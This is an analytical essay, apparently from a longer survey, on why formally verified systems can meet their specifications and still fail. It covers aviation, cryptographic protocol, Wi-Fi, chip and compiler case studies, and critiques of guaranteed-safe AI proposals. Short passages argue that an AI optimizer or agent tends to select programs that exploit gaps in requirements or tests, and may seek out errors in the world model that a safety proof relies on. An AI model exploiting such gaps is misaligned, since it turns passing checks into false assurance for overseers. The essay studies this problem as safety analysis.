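One reply is that nobody can certify that an engineer's model of a bridge is complete either, and people still cross bridges. This reply seems right for the model gap. The argument applies a general uncertainty about empirical knowledge to software, much as Smith had applied it to missile systems. It also doesn't show that the gap is large, since a gap that nobody can certify closed may be tiny or even closed.

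The requirement gap is somewhat different, because the requirement may not exist yet. The manager may have had no opinion about large refunds before the first one, in which case researching her wishes would not have produced the right rule.

The way people produce the program matters as well. A bridge does not search for errors in the engineer's calculations, but an optimizer that tries many programs and keeps the highest scorer will tend to select one that benefits from an error in the requirements or the tests. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that one candidate program in 10,000 exploits an omission, and that any such program gets the top score. A programmer who writes a single program has a 0.01 percent chance of exploiting the omission. An optimizer that tries 50,000 independent candidates will end up with such a program with probability

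$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{50{,}000} \approx 0.993.$$

The requirements, the model and the tests are the same in both cases, but in the optimizer's case a pass is much weaker evidence that people will like the program. The formula $E(P, R, M) = \text{pass}$ does not include how many candidates failed first. This is probably the best reason to think the gaps deserve more attention now that AI agents write programs, and it goes beyond the general point that empirical knowledge is fallible.

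In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young makes the bolder claim that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental limits, not just practical ones. One result, from work in progress, is that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. Roughly, this means nobody knows a method that solves every large instance in a reasonable time. Like Rice's theorem, this result concerns methods that must work in all cases, not any particular system.

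### The probability of perfection

An engineer can ask how likely a system is to fail even without a certificate that the gaps are closed. Aviation rules set targets for this probability, and Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, explains where the best-known one comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years will fly about $10^7$ hours. If there are 100 ways for a catastrophe to happen, and none should be expected in the fleet's lifetime, each must have a probability of about $10^{-9}$ per hour. Nobody can establish a rate this low by testing, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

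The guidelines for aircraft software therefore prescribe checks that the software correctly implements its requirements. They list 65 objectives for the second-highest level of assurance and 66 for the highest. Rushby associates these levels with failure rates of $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, and asks how one extra objective, a stricter kind of test coverage, could make software a hundred times more reliable.

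Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, suggested a way to connect correctness with failure rates. He called software *perfect* if it will never fail, however long people use it. An assessor may refuse to call a program perfect but still put a probability on it. One way to understand this number is to imagine all the programs that similar teams might have written for the same job, and to ask what fraction of them would be perfect. A perfect program never fails, so on a randomly chosen demand

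$$\Pr(\text{fails}) = \Pr(\text{fails} \mid \text{imperfect}) \times \Pr(\text{imperfect}) \le \Pr(\text{imperfect}).$$

The idea is most useful for systems with two channels, such as a complicated reactor controller and a simple backup that shuts the reactor down. Engineers cannot just multiply the two failure rates, because both channels may fail on the same difficult demands. If each fails on one demand in 1,000, and it is always the same one, then both fail together once in 1,000 demands and not once in a million. Perfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next. The backup is perfect or imperfect before any demand arrives, and a demand that defeats the controller does not change that. Rushby, drawing on joint work with Littlewood, concludes that

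$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) \le \Pr(\text{controller fails}) \times \Pr(\text{backup imperfect}).$$

Formal verification can lower the probability that the backup is imperfect, but Rushby lists what might still be wrong afterwards. The requirements or assumptions may be mistaken, which he considers the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. He assigns the other hazards to formal verification itself. The formal version of the requirements and assumptions may be contradictory, though engineers can rule this out by showing that the axioms have a model. It may also misstate them or leave out part of the system, such as the step from an analysed design to running code, and the prover may be unsound. Of the last three hazards, Rushby worries most about misstatement, then about omissions, and least about the prover.

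Here is the calculation for a verified backup at a chemical plant. All the numbers are invented.

| What could go wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| The formal statement misstates the written requirement | 0.002 |
| The analysis leaves out something that matters | 0.001 |
| The prover accepted a false proof | 0.00001 |
| The main controller fails on a given demand | 0.001 |

The probability that the backup is imperfect is at most the sum of the first three rows, 0.00301. Multiplying this by the controller's failure rate gives about 0.000003, or three failures of the whole system per million demands.

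This figure includes the judgments that the specification has consistent axioms, expresses the written requirement, and covers enough of the system. It excludes the judgment that the written requirement is right, although Littlewood's notion of perfection includes it. Rushby leaves it out because a backup takes its requirements directly from the safety case, the overall argument that the plant is safe, and an error there would discredit much more than the software. That is a good reason to make somebody else responsible for such an error, but excluding the error from the figure does not make its probability zero.

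Suppose there is a 0.005 probability that the safety case gives the wrong shutdown temperature, that both channels use it, and that it causes a failure on one demand in 100. This adds $0.005 \times 0.01 = 0.00005$, or 50 failures per million demands, compared with three from everything in the table. A second channel offers no protection against a mistake that both channels share. To account for such common factors, Rushby mentions reserving some probability for the case in which the controller always fails and the backup is certainly imperfect. An assessor could include a faulty safety case in that reserve, and with these numbers it would dominate the result.

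Rushby thinks an assessor could plausibly assign a probability of about $10^{-4}$ to misstatement, a similar figure to omissions, and $10^{-5}$ or less to an error in the prover. These are degrees of belief, and it's hard to see what experience could support them. By a standard statistical rule, one would need some 30,000 comparable verified programs without a misstatement to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below $10^{-4}$. Rushby himself reports that when researchers analysed a number of specifications in the Z language by machine for the first time, most had flaws.

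His remedy is to "challenge" a specification by trying to prove things that ought to follow from it. For the turnstile, one could try to prove that anyone who pays can get in. The attempt would fail because, under the assumptions, every coin signal comes from a payment but a payment might not produce a coin signal. Challenges like this surely make misstatements less likely, but an assessor who has a list of the corrected mistakes still has to guess how many remain.

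### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar argument for AI systems whose failures could be catastrophic. Each system would come with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The structure is close to Zave and Jackson's, with the world model in place of $W$.

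Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component. The lowest option for the world model is to have none, which leaves the assumptions hidden in the training data. Above that are learned simulators that nobody can inspect, then causal models audited by human experts, and finally models proved to be sound simplifications of physics. The highest grade of specification would encode everything that humans might want in any context. Their nearer-term examples are much more modest, such as translating a program into another language with a proof that it behaves the same, or building a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

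The guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and the system takes a million steps, this is only about 0.37. Raising it to 0.999 would require an $\varepsilon$ of about one in a billion. The proof provides no evidence for such a figure; that evidence has to come from comparing the model with the world. The comparison must also cover the situations the AI system brings about, because a system that searches hard for successful plans may find the places where the model is wrong, just as Jitskit's agent found the predictable values.

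Critics may object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. They add that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a system can be dangerous if it models the world well enough to carry out one harmful plan, while a guarantee of safety needs a model that covers every way the system could cause harm.

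They also reply that the objection is "fully general", because every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is correct, and the same reply applies to Krentsel and colleagues' point about the model gap. It shows that the approach is no worse than its rivals in this respect, but not that anyone can obtain the small probabilities that the word "guaranteed" suggests.

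Human behaviour is especially hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should specify a set of possible behaviours and the verifier should check them all. A larger set is more likely to include what people really do, but fewer systems will pass. For example, no waist-high turnstile will pass if the designer allows for visitors who jump.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove things. Dickson adds that even with complete rules, software could hardly obtain accurate enough data about initial conditions to derive strong guarantees. Steve Omohundro, a proponent of provably safe systems, replied in the post's comments that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have formal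 models for their own fields. He also argued that the halting problem is no obstacle, since designers can choose systems they can verify.

Omohundro is right about the halting problem, but his answer about physics doesn't deal with initial conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics. Another commenter argued that even in software, one can prove that a program does what its owner wants, but to prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, one would first have to describe every way the rest of the world might break.

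Omohundro then described the narrower aim of securing infrastructure against attacks by AI systems, for example by proving that hardware does not leak cryptographic keys to a specified class of attackers. The critics objected less to this. One commenter called it a potentially useful supplement, but noted that a hostile AI system could act outside the protected infrastructure. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another critic also welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. The speaker adds that one proposal about biology would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

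The results so far are modest. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk supporting the approach, the speaker describes a neural network that had learned to add. An automated tool extracted the network's method as Python code, and the researchers proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example, and addition is one of the few tasks for which both gaps can close. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites further components, such as learned models with a measurable error, but presents formally analysable world models as a vision for the next generation of agents.

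In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates. Yu also asks which measurements would connect a model's behaviour to safety in operation. By late 2026, then, the programme seems to have produced components and small demonstrations, but no guarantee for a general-purpose AI system that acts in the open world.

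## Case reports of systems that met their specification and failed

Accident investigators and security researchers have documented some failures in enough detail to identify the false assumption. In most of the cases below, the system did what its designers had written down. The two exceptions are the Mars Climate Orbiter, which was lost because software violated its specification, and the VIPER microprocessor, which never failed but whose promoters advertised a proof that nobody had finished.

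### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's signals. Smith recounts that the people assessing the threat did not believe the report, because the system was new, tensions were not especially high, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. An attempt to override the system failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

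A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds. If the radar sends out pulses less than that apart, it can match the echo to a later pulse and make the moon appear much closer than it is. The designers had not predicted lunar echoes, so this was a model gap.

Smith uses the alarm to argue that a proof would not have helped, because it would have relied on the same model. That seems right, but the alarm is weak evidence about verified systems. Smith notes that nobody had proved this system correct, and his account includes no written requirement to compare it with.

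He also mentions two later false alarms. In one, an operator had loaded a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack onto a computer that then went into service automatically when the main one had a problem. This was a model gap, because the software was built on the assumption that its input came from real sensors. In the other, a faulty chip, which was part of the trusted base, put random digits into the count of missiles.

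### Nine seconds at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The Polish accident commission's 1994 report describes how the aircraft's logic delayed the braking.

After landing, panels called spoilers rise from the wings and press the aircraft onto its wheels, and thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forward. Both are dangerous in flight. In 1991 a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in mid-air, and all 223 people on board died. The A320's software therefore kept the spoilers and reversers locked until sensors indicated that the aircraft had landed. The spoilers could deploy only if

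$$(\text{load on each main leg} \ge 6.3 \text{ tonnes}) \ \text{ or } \ (\text{wheel speed} > 72 \text{ knots}).$$

The reversers required the load condition.

The crew expected a crosswind, so they flew faster than usual and touched down on the right wheels first. The wind had become a tailwind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those seconds the left leg carried no load, and the wheels were turning too slowly on the wet surface. Neither condition for releasing the spoilers and reversers was met, so the software kept them locked, as its specification required. By the time all the brakes worked, too little runway was left to stop in.

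In Zave and Jackson's scheme, the specification $S$ is the rule above, and the requirement $R$ is that the braking devices work on the ground and never in the air. Satisfying $S$ ensures $R$ only under the domain assumption $W$ that an aircraft on the ground has weight on both legs or fast-turning wheels. $W$ was false for nine seconds, which makes this a model gap. The A320's logic fits a description by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, who wrote in a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM that accidents most often happen when a controller's model of a process does not match the process's actual state.

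Airbus later lowered the required load to 2 tonnes. The change helps only once both legs are down, and it makes deployment in the air slightly more likely, so the designers still had to weigh that risk against the risk of late deployment on landing.

The commission mainly blamed the crew's decisions and treated the design of the braking system as an influence on the outcome. Ladkin proposes that specifications for systems with human operators take the form "if the operator does such-and-such, the system will do so-and-so". Under such a specification, a crew's mistake makes the condition false, so the system still passes. This is logically consistent, but it means that verification can count as successful even when there is an accident.

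### A protocol for honest participants

A formal analysis can state its assumptions openly and still mislead people who apply the result elsewhere. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two parties on a network confirm each other's identity. Each party has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that party, and a private key for decrypting it. Let $\{X\}_B$ stand for $X$ encrypted so that only $B$ can read it. Alice ($A$) and her bank ($B$) exchange three messages that contain fresh random numbers $N_A$ and $N_B$:

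$$A \to B: \{N_A, A\}_B \qquad B \to A: \{N_A, N_B\}_A \qquad A \to B: \{N_B\}_B$$

Only the bank can read the first message, so Alice concludes that whoever returns $N_A$ is the bank. Only Alice can read the second, so the bank concludes that whoever returns $N_B$ is Alice.

Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, analysed the protocol in a logic of what each party is entitled to believe, and the result supported it. They stated that their logic did not attempt to deal with untrustworthy participants. In 1995 Gavin Lowe published an attack that needs one. Mallory is a legitimate user of the network, and Alice chooses to contact him:

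1. Alice sends Mallory her number and name, encrypted for him.
2. Mallory decrypts them, encrypts them again for the bank, and sends them on as if he were Alice.
3. The bank replies with $N_A$ and $N_B$, encrypted for Alice. Mallory cannot read this, so he forwards it to her.
4. Alice takes it for Mallory's reply. She decrypts it and returns $N_B$, encrypted for Mallory.
5. Mallory encrypts $N_B$ for the bank, which now accepts him as Alice.

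Mallory can then ask the bank to move Alice's money into his account. Alice and the bank have followed the protocol exactly, and Mallory has not broken any encryption. The 1989 analysis assumed that all participants were honest, so the attack doesn't contradict it. The attack exposes a model gap, because that assumption may suit a network of colleagues but not a bank.

Lowe repaired the protocol by putting the bank's name in the second message. Alice, who expects a reply from Mallory, then sees the wrong name and stops. In 1996 he showed that a model checker, a program that searches all possible runs of a small system, could find the original attack automatically. He checked the repaired protocol the same way and proved by hand that the result extends to larger systems. Formal methods thus revealed the flaw once somebody changed the environment model, but nothing in the earlier analysis would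 have prompted that change.

### Installing a key twice

WPA2 is the security standard that most Wi-Fi networks used in the 2010s. A phone and an access point begin with a four-message "handshake" that gives them a shared key for encrypting data. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved that the handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity.

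*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) shows how to break the encryption without learning the key. When the phone receives the third message, it installs the key and sets a packet counter to its starting value. If the access point does not receive the fourth message, it resends the third, and the phone reinstalls the same key and resets the counter. An attacker can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

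The reset matters because the phone uses the key and the counter to produce a stream of bits $S$, and it combines each packet $P$ with such a stream. The combination $P \oplus S$ has a 1 wherever the two differ. If the counter repeats, two packets get the same stream, and an eavesdropper can cancel it:

$$(P_1 \oplus S) \oplus (P_2 \oplus S) = P_1 \oplus P_2.$$

Anyone who knows or can guess $P_1$ can now calculate $P_2$. The 2005 theorem still holds, because the key is still secret and both identities are genuine. Vanhoef and Piessens explain that the proofs had not modelled how the key is installed. One can call this a model gap, or a requirement gap because nobody had required that a phone install each key only once. Repairing either the model or the requirements would have meant mentioning installation.

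Some products escaped this attack by violating the standard. Windows and Apple's iOS ignored a repeated third message, which the standard told them to accept, and were vulnerable only to a related attack on another handshake. A conformance test would have favoured more vulnerable products over them. Some Android and Linux devices did worse than the rest because their software followed a suggestion in the standard to erase the key from memory after installing it. When the third message arrived again, they installed an all-zero key.

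### VIPER

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence research station, designed the VIPER microprocessor in the 1980s for use in systems such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, traces its history from the first papers to a lawsuit. A team of three described the chip at four levels and planned to prove that these descriptions agreed. The top level specifies what each instruction does to the memory and the registers, the chip's small internal stores. The major-state level divides each instruction into steps. The block level describes the main units, such as the arithmetic unit, and the gate level describes the circuit in enough detail to manufacture it.

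John Cullyer, who led the team, took three weeks to prove by hand that the top two levels agreed. Avra Cohn, at Cambridge, then repeated the work with HOL, a theorem prover in the LCF family. She needed six months and more than a million steps of inference, and found that the major-state description was wrong, so the hand proof had reached a false conclusion. *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) describes one such error, in which the check for illegal instructions applied to the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. Cohn finished her proof with corrected descriptions.

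This was the only complete formal proof in the project:

| Descriptions compared | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top level and major-state level | machine-checked proof | complete |
| Top level and block level | partial machine-checked analysis | stopped before the final comparison |
| Block level and gate level | simulation with over 6,000 test patterns | no proof that the patterns covered every case |

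The complete proof also did not show that the arithmetic unit was correct. Cohn points out in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that the same expression represents the unit at both levels, so the proof never had to evaluate it. The proof would still have succeeded if that expression had described a unit that adds incorrectly.

The block level does describe the arithmetic in detail, and the work stopped there. For an addition, the top level cuts a 34-bit sum down to 32 bits, while the block level starts from a 33-bit sum. Brock and Hunt think it is fairly obvious that the results are the same, but the theorem prover lacked the theory of bit strings needed to show this, and other comparisons were less obvious.

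RSRE used a method called "intelligent exhaustion" between the block and gate levels. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so a single test can cover two cases. Simulation done this way can be as good as a proof if someone shows that the tests together cover every case, but RSRE had not shown this. It had also tested the 32-bit arithmetic unit as eight separate 4-bit slices, with only ordinary engineering arguments that the assembled unit would work.

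Even a complete chain of proofs would have left out some of VIPER's safety features. The designers made the chip stop if its memory did not respond in time, but the top-level specification did not mention such delays. It did not cover resetting the chip either.

Promotional material nevertheless offered buyers "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Cohn objected that nobody can prove anything about a chip or an intention, only about descriptions of them. She wrote that verification involves "a pair of models", one of what the designers want and one of the physical chip, and called the fit of each "uncheckable and possibly imperfect". Smith had put a single model between a program and the world. Cohn's account has two possible sources of error, since the specification may misstate what the designers want and the model of the chip may be inaccurate.

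She had examples of both kinds of mismatch. The descriptions contained errors that the designers had not intended and that were absent from the chips, which the manufacturers seem to have built from different documents. RSRE supplied the block level partly as a diagram, and she herself swapped the names of two lines when translating it into logic. She derived plausible results from the faulty version and discovered the mistake only later, by an unsystematic inspection.

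People can compare a description with a chip by testing the chip, and Cohn suggested letting designers read the formal version, so "uncheckable" is a little strong. Her point was that nobody can complete the comparison by proof.

The advertising led to a legal dispute. Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, passed on a Computer Weekly article about Teknis, an Australian firm developing a railway-crossing control system with VIPER. Teknis threatened legal action for misrepresentation. Charter Technologies, the ministry's commercial licensee, claimed that nobody had shown it Cohn's findings until mid-1989, about a year after she reported them. Charter sued the ministry in January 1991 but went into liquidation before the court could consider what counts as a mathematical proof.

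In May 1991 a defence minister told Parliament that theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER was "proved" but that nobody had found an error in its design (Hansard, 1991). He also said the ministry did not use VIPER in any safety-critical system. MacKenzie agrees that no bug had turned up in the chips, so Charter's complaint was about how the evidence was described. The lack of known bugs does not settle it, because a chip can be free of faults without anyone having proved it.

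VIPER's defenders had two replies. Citing Fetzer, John Kershaw, one of its designers, conceded in a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report that nobody can strictly claim to have proved a physical device correct. That is true, but the main criticism was about missing links between written descriptions, where proof was possible. Martyn Thomas, the head of a software company, argued that if only fully formal proofs count, most of mathematics is unproved. He was right about mathematics, but an ordinary mathematical proof must also cover every case, and nobody had shown that RSRE's test patterns did.

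A ministry standard published in April 1991 distinguished two senses of "proof". In a "Formal Proof", every step follows by a rule of logic, while a "Rigorous Argument" is the kind scientists publish. The ministry preferred formal proof.

### A broken specification on the way to Mars

NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter is an example of a failure of integrity. The spacecraft fired small thrusters during its flight in 1999, and a program on the ground reported the effect of each firing to the navigators. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program produced pound-force-seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of about 4.45. They had planned for the orbiter to pass about 226 kilometres above Mars. According to NASA's investigation board, it passed at about 57 kilometres, well below the minimum survivable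 altitude of about 80 kilometres.

Here the requirement was right, but the program violated it, and whoever accepted the program for use left an evaluation gap. A tester could have found the error by calculating the effect of one firing by hand, in newton-seconds, and comparing it with the program's output. Checking the file's format would not have revealed the error, since a number in the wrong unit looks like any other number. The board found that the project had not tested this interface rigorously enough. At Warsaw, testing against the specification would not have revealed the problem, because the A320's software would have passed.

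### Do unsafe requirements cause nearly all accidents?

Leveson writes in her column that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". She says that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen in 40 years involved a faulty implementation of "correct, complete, and safe requirements", and she concludes that formal verification would not have prevented any of them.

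The Warsaw accident supports Leveson's claim. So does her own example of software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in Ariane 5. The Mars Climate Orbiter seems to be a counterexample. Leveson could reply that its requirements were incomplete because they should also have made the navigation software reject implausible values. But she could say something similar about almost any programming error, since a further requirement could usually have caught it. If "complete" means that the requirements guard against every programming mistake, no accident could count against the claim.

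The narrower claim, that more accidents come from bad requirements than from bad code, can be tested. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017) summarises data that Robyn Lutz published in 1993 on safety-related software errors found during integration and system testing. Engineers found 87 on the Voyager spacecraft and 122 on Galileo. Lutz concluded that these errors arose mostly from differences between the documented requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the system.

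That only partly supports Leveson. Of the faults in what the software did, Lutz classed 52 percent on Voyager and 47 percent on Galileo as behavioural, meaning that the software did not conform to its requirements. A fault can also originate with requirements that are safe, because a programmer may misunderstand a sound requirement. The errors Lutz counted were ones that engineers had caught before they could cause an accident, and earlier testing had presumably removed many simple coding mistakes by then.

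In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski studied how the requirements of seven spacecraft changed after critical problems in flight. The data in the published version, Lutz and Mikulski (2003), come from an institutional database of anomaly reports. To their surprise, the old requirements had rarely been incorrect. Almost all the changes added requirements to handle rare events or to compensate for failed or limited hardware. Many of these cases look like model gaps, in which a sound requirement no longer covered the conditions the spacecraft encountered.

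Prokop (2024), NASA's technical fellow for software, lists significant software failures and notes which of them involved missing code. In one set of such incidents, missing code accounted for 40 percent of the errors, and none of the errors came from a compiler, programming language, operating system or development tool. This suggests that the lower parts of the trusted base rarely cause such failures. It does not settle Leveson's claim, since code can be missing because nobody required it or because a programmer forgot it.

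Daniel Jackson (not the Michael Jackson of the turnstile example), Millett and Thomas edited a National Academies report on dependable software. In a letter about the column, they wrote that their report had identified the same misconceptions. Their letter adds expert agreement but not another count of accidents.

Leveson is probably right that requirements deserve more attention than code in safety-critical systems. Her conclusion about formal verification doesn't follow, because accidents come from the faults that checking failed to remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of projects begins with 900 coding faults and 100 requirement faults. Testing and proof remove 99 percent of the coding faults but only 20 percent of the requirement faults. That leaves 9 coding faults and 80 requirement faults, so if each is equally likely to cause an accident, about 90 percent of accidents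 will come from requirements. Someone who looked only at the accidents might conclude that checking code is pointless, when it had removed 891 faults.

Leveson's remark about risk estimates has the same problem. She reports that for virtually every accident she examined, a probabilistic risk assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. If regulators require a favourable assessment before a system may operate, every system in operation will have had one, whether or not it later has an accident. Her observation shows that favourable assessments can be wrong, but not how often.

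Hindsight affects the classification too. The rule about weight on both legs looked like an obvious mistake after Warsaw, but it had looked like a sensible precaution when the Lauda Air crash was only two years in the past. Anyone who sorts accidents by cause also depends on where investigators chose to look. In an article on spacecraft accidents, Leveson complains that investigators implicated the software in several official reports but never investigated how it was developed.

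One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that a system is safe because it meets its specification, and engineers can learn from the details what to add next time. Since 2017, for example, anyone who analyses a handshake has had reason to check when each side installs the key. Such cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, though, because that would require starting with a list of verified systems, including those that have never failed.

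## Experiments and audits that count faults in verified software, specifications and tests

Case reports start from a failure, but researchers can also search a verified system for faults whether or not it has ever failed. This shows how many faults a particular search found and which part of the system they were in, but like case reports, it doesn't give a failure rate.

### Random programs and a verified compiler

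CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a machine-checked proof. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) state in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that if CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, and the program never does anything that the C standard leaves undefined, then the output behaves as the source code specifies. The theorem does not cover programs that CompCert fails to compile.

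Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs. Nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, so they compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. This method requires each program to have only one correct result, so Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves to the compiler.

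In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. CompCert 1.6, for example, got this function wrong:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, and −1 is less than both, so the function should return 1. CompCert's version returned 0, which would be right only if the machine compared the numbers as unsigned integers, with −1 converted to 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in the front end, the part that reads the source code, which the proof did not cover. Partly because of these bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover such conversions.

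Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, which can be no lower than −32,768. The description omitted this limit, so the proof succeeded anyway. The assembler, which runs next, rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes.

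"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes tests using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The tests found bugs in the middle end, the part that optimises the program, of every other compiler tested, but none in CompCert's. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith had found no errors that produced wrong code, after about six years of processor time.

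John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, and CompCert miscompiled none of them. By the statistical rule used earlier for verified backups, no failures in a million tests gives 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about three per million, but only for programs like Csmith's. The unverified compilers GCC and Clang did almost as well with their optimisers off. GCC failed once in the first run, and neither failed in the second. In favour of CompCert, Regehr argues that it generates better code than GCC and Clang do with their optimisers off, and that they would miscompile a few programs in a million with their optimisers on.

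Xavier Leroy, CompCert's main developer, mentioned in a reply that Csmith had found cases in which the compiler stopped with an internal error. This is consistent with the compiler's correctness theorem, but it leaves the programmer without compiled code.

The count of 325 bugs has limits. Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion. Developers also fixed many of the bugs it found, so later compiler versions may do better on Csmith's programs than on other people's. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) says it is unclear whether real applications contain the code patterns that trigger such bugs. Csmith also had bugs of its own, though Regehr estimates in *Who Fuzzes the Fuzzer?* that the team found ten or more compiler bugs for each one in Csmith.

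Monniaux and Boulmé later catalogued faults in CompCert and two modified versions, though they did not count them systematically, and most were in similar places. In one modified version, the code that prints the final instructions wrote "and" where the verified part had chosen "nand", which gives the opposite result. In CompCert itself, a routine for copying memory on four types of processor contained a wrong test, and the compiler produced incorrect code without warning. CompCert also reflected a misreading of the C rule about which of two variables with the same name a program refers to, so it reserved three bytes where the standard required four.

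The catalogue also includes faults that had not yet done any harm. For some operations, CompCert's formal description left out registers that the processor overwrites. This apparently never caused wrong code, because CompCert kept nothing lasting in those registers. But a developer could have added a common optimisation that relied on those registers and proved the new compiler correct, and the compiler could still have produced wrong programs.

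### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of its data on several servers so that it can continue if one fails. The protocols that keep these copies in agreement are notoriously hard to implement. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and specifications, and tested the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages and simulated disk errors. They found 16 bugs, and the developers fixed or confirmed nearly all of them.

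The table lists the bugs by location, next to those from the 2011 compiler study. The compiler column leaves out the few crashes because Yang and colleagues do not say where in CompCert they occurred.

| Location | CompCert | Three distributed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Verified optimisations or protocols | 0 | 0 |
| Unverified surrounding code | 6 | 11 |
| Specification or formal description of the machine | 2 | 2 |
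| Verification tools | not examined | 3 |

The 11 bugs in the second row were in or around the *shim layer*, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Chapar's algorithm assumed that each message arrives exactly once, but its servers used UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could therefore overwrite a newer one. Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang, even though these systems are meant to keep a service running.

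One specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. The program checked that a post contained "Uploaded" and then asserted that the post was not empty. After the first check, that assertion could never fail, so the program met its specification vacuously. The author had meant to check that the post's photo was there.

The other specification bug is disputed. IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect only once, so a request to add 1 to a counter could add 2 if the network delivered it twice. The program did remove duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this off, it still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission, and that their understanding of "linearizability", the property they had claimed, did not include this requirement. They added a comment to the code to say so.

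The tool bugs were the most serious for the proofs themselves. IronFleet's build program read the verifier's report only as far as the count of errors. If the prover crashed, that count was zero, and the build program missed the crash because it was reported on a later line. It would then accept any program, even one that asserted a plain falsehood. Such a crash could easily happen, because IronFleet's developers had shipped the prover with incompatible libraries. Both faults were outside the code that reasons about proofs.

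The count of zero for protocols depends on how bugs are classified. One of the 11 bugs in the second row occurred in a function generated from verified code. The function ran out of memory for its nested calls and crashed when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. Fonseca and colleagues attribute this bug to the environment in which the code ran, since the proof had not considered memory. That is reasonable, but counting bugs by the line that crashes would give one instead of zero.

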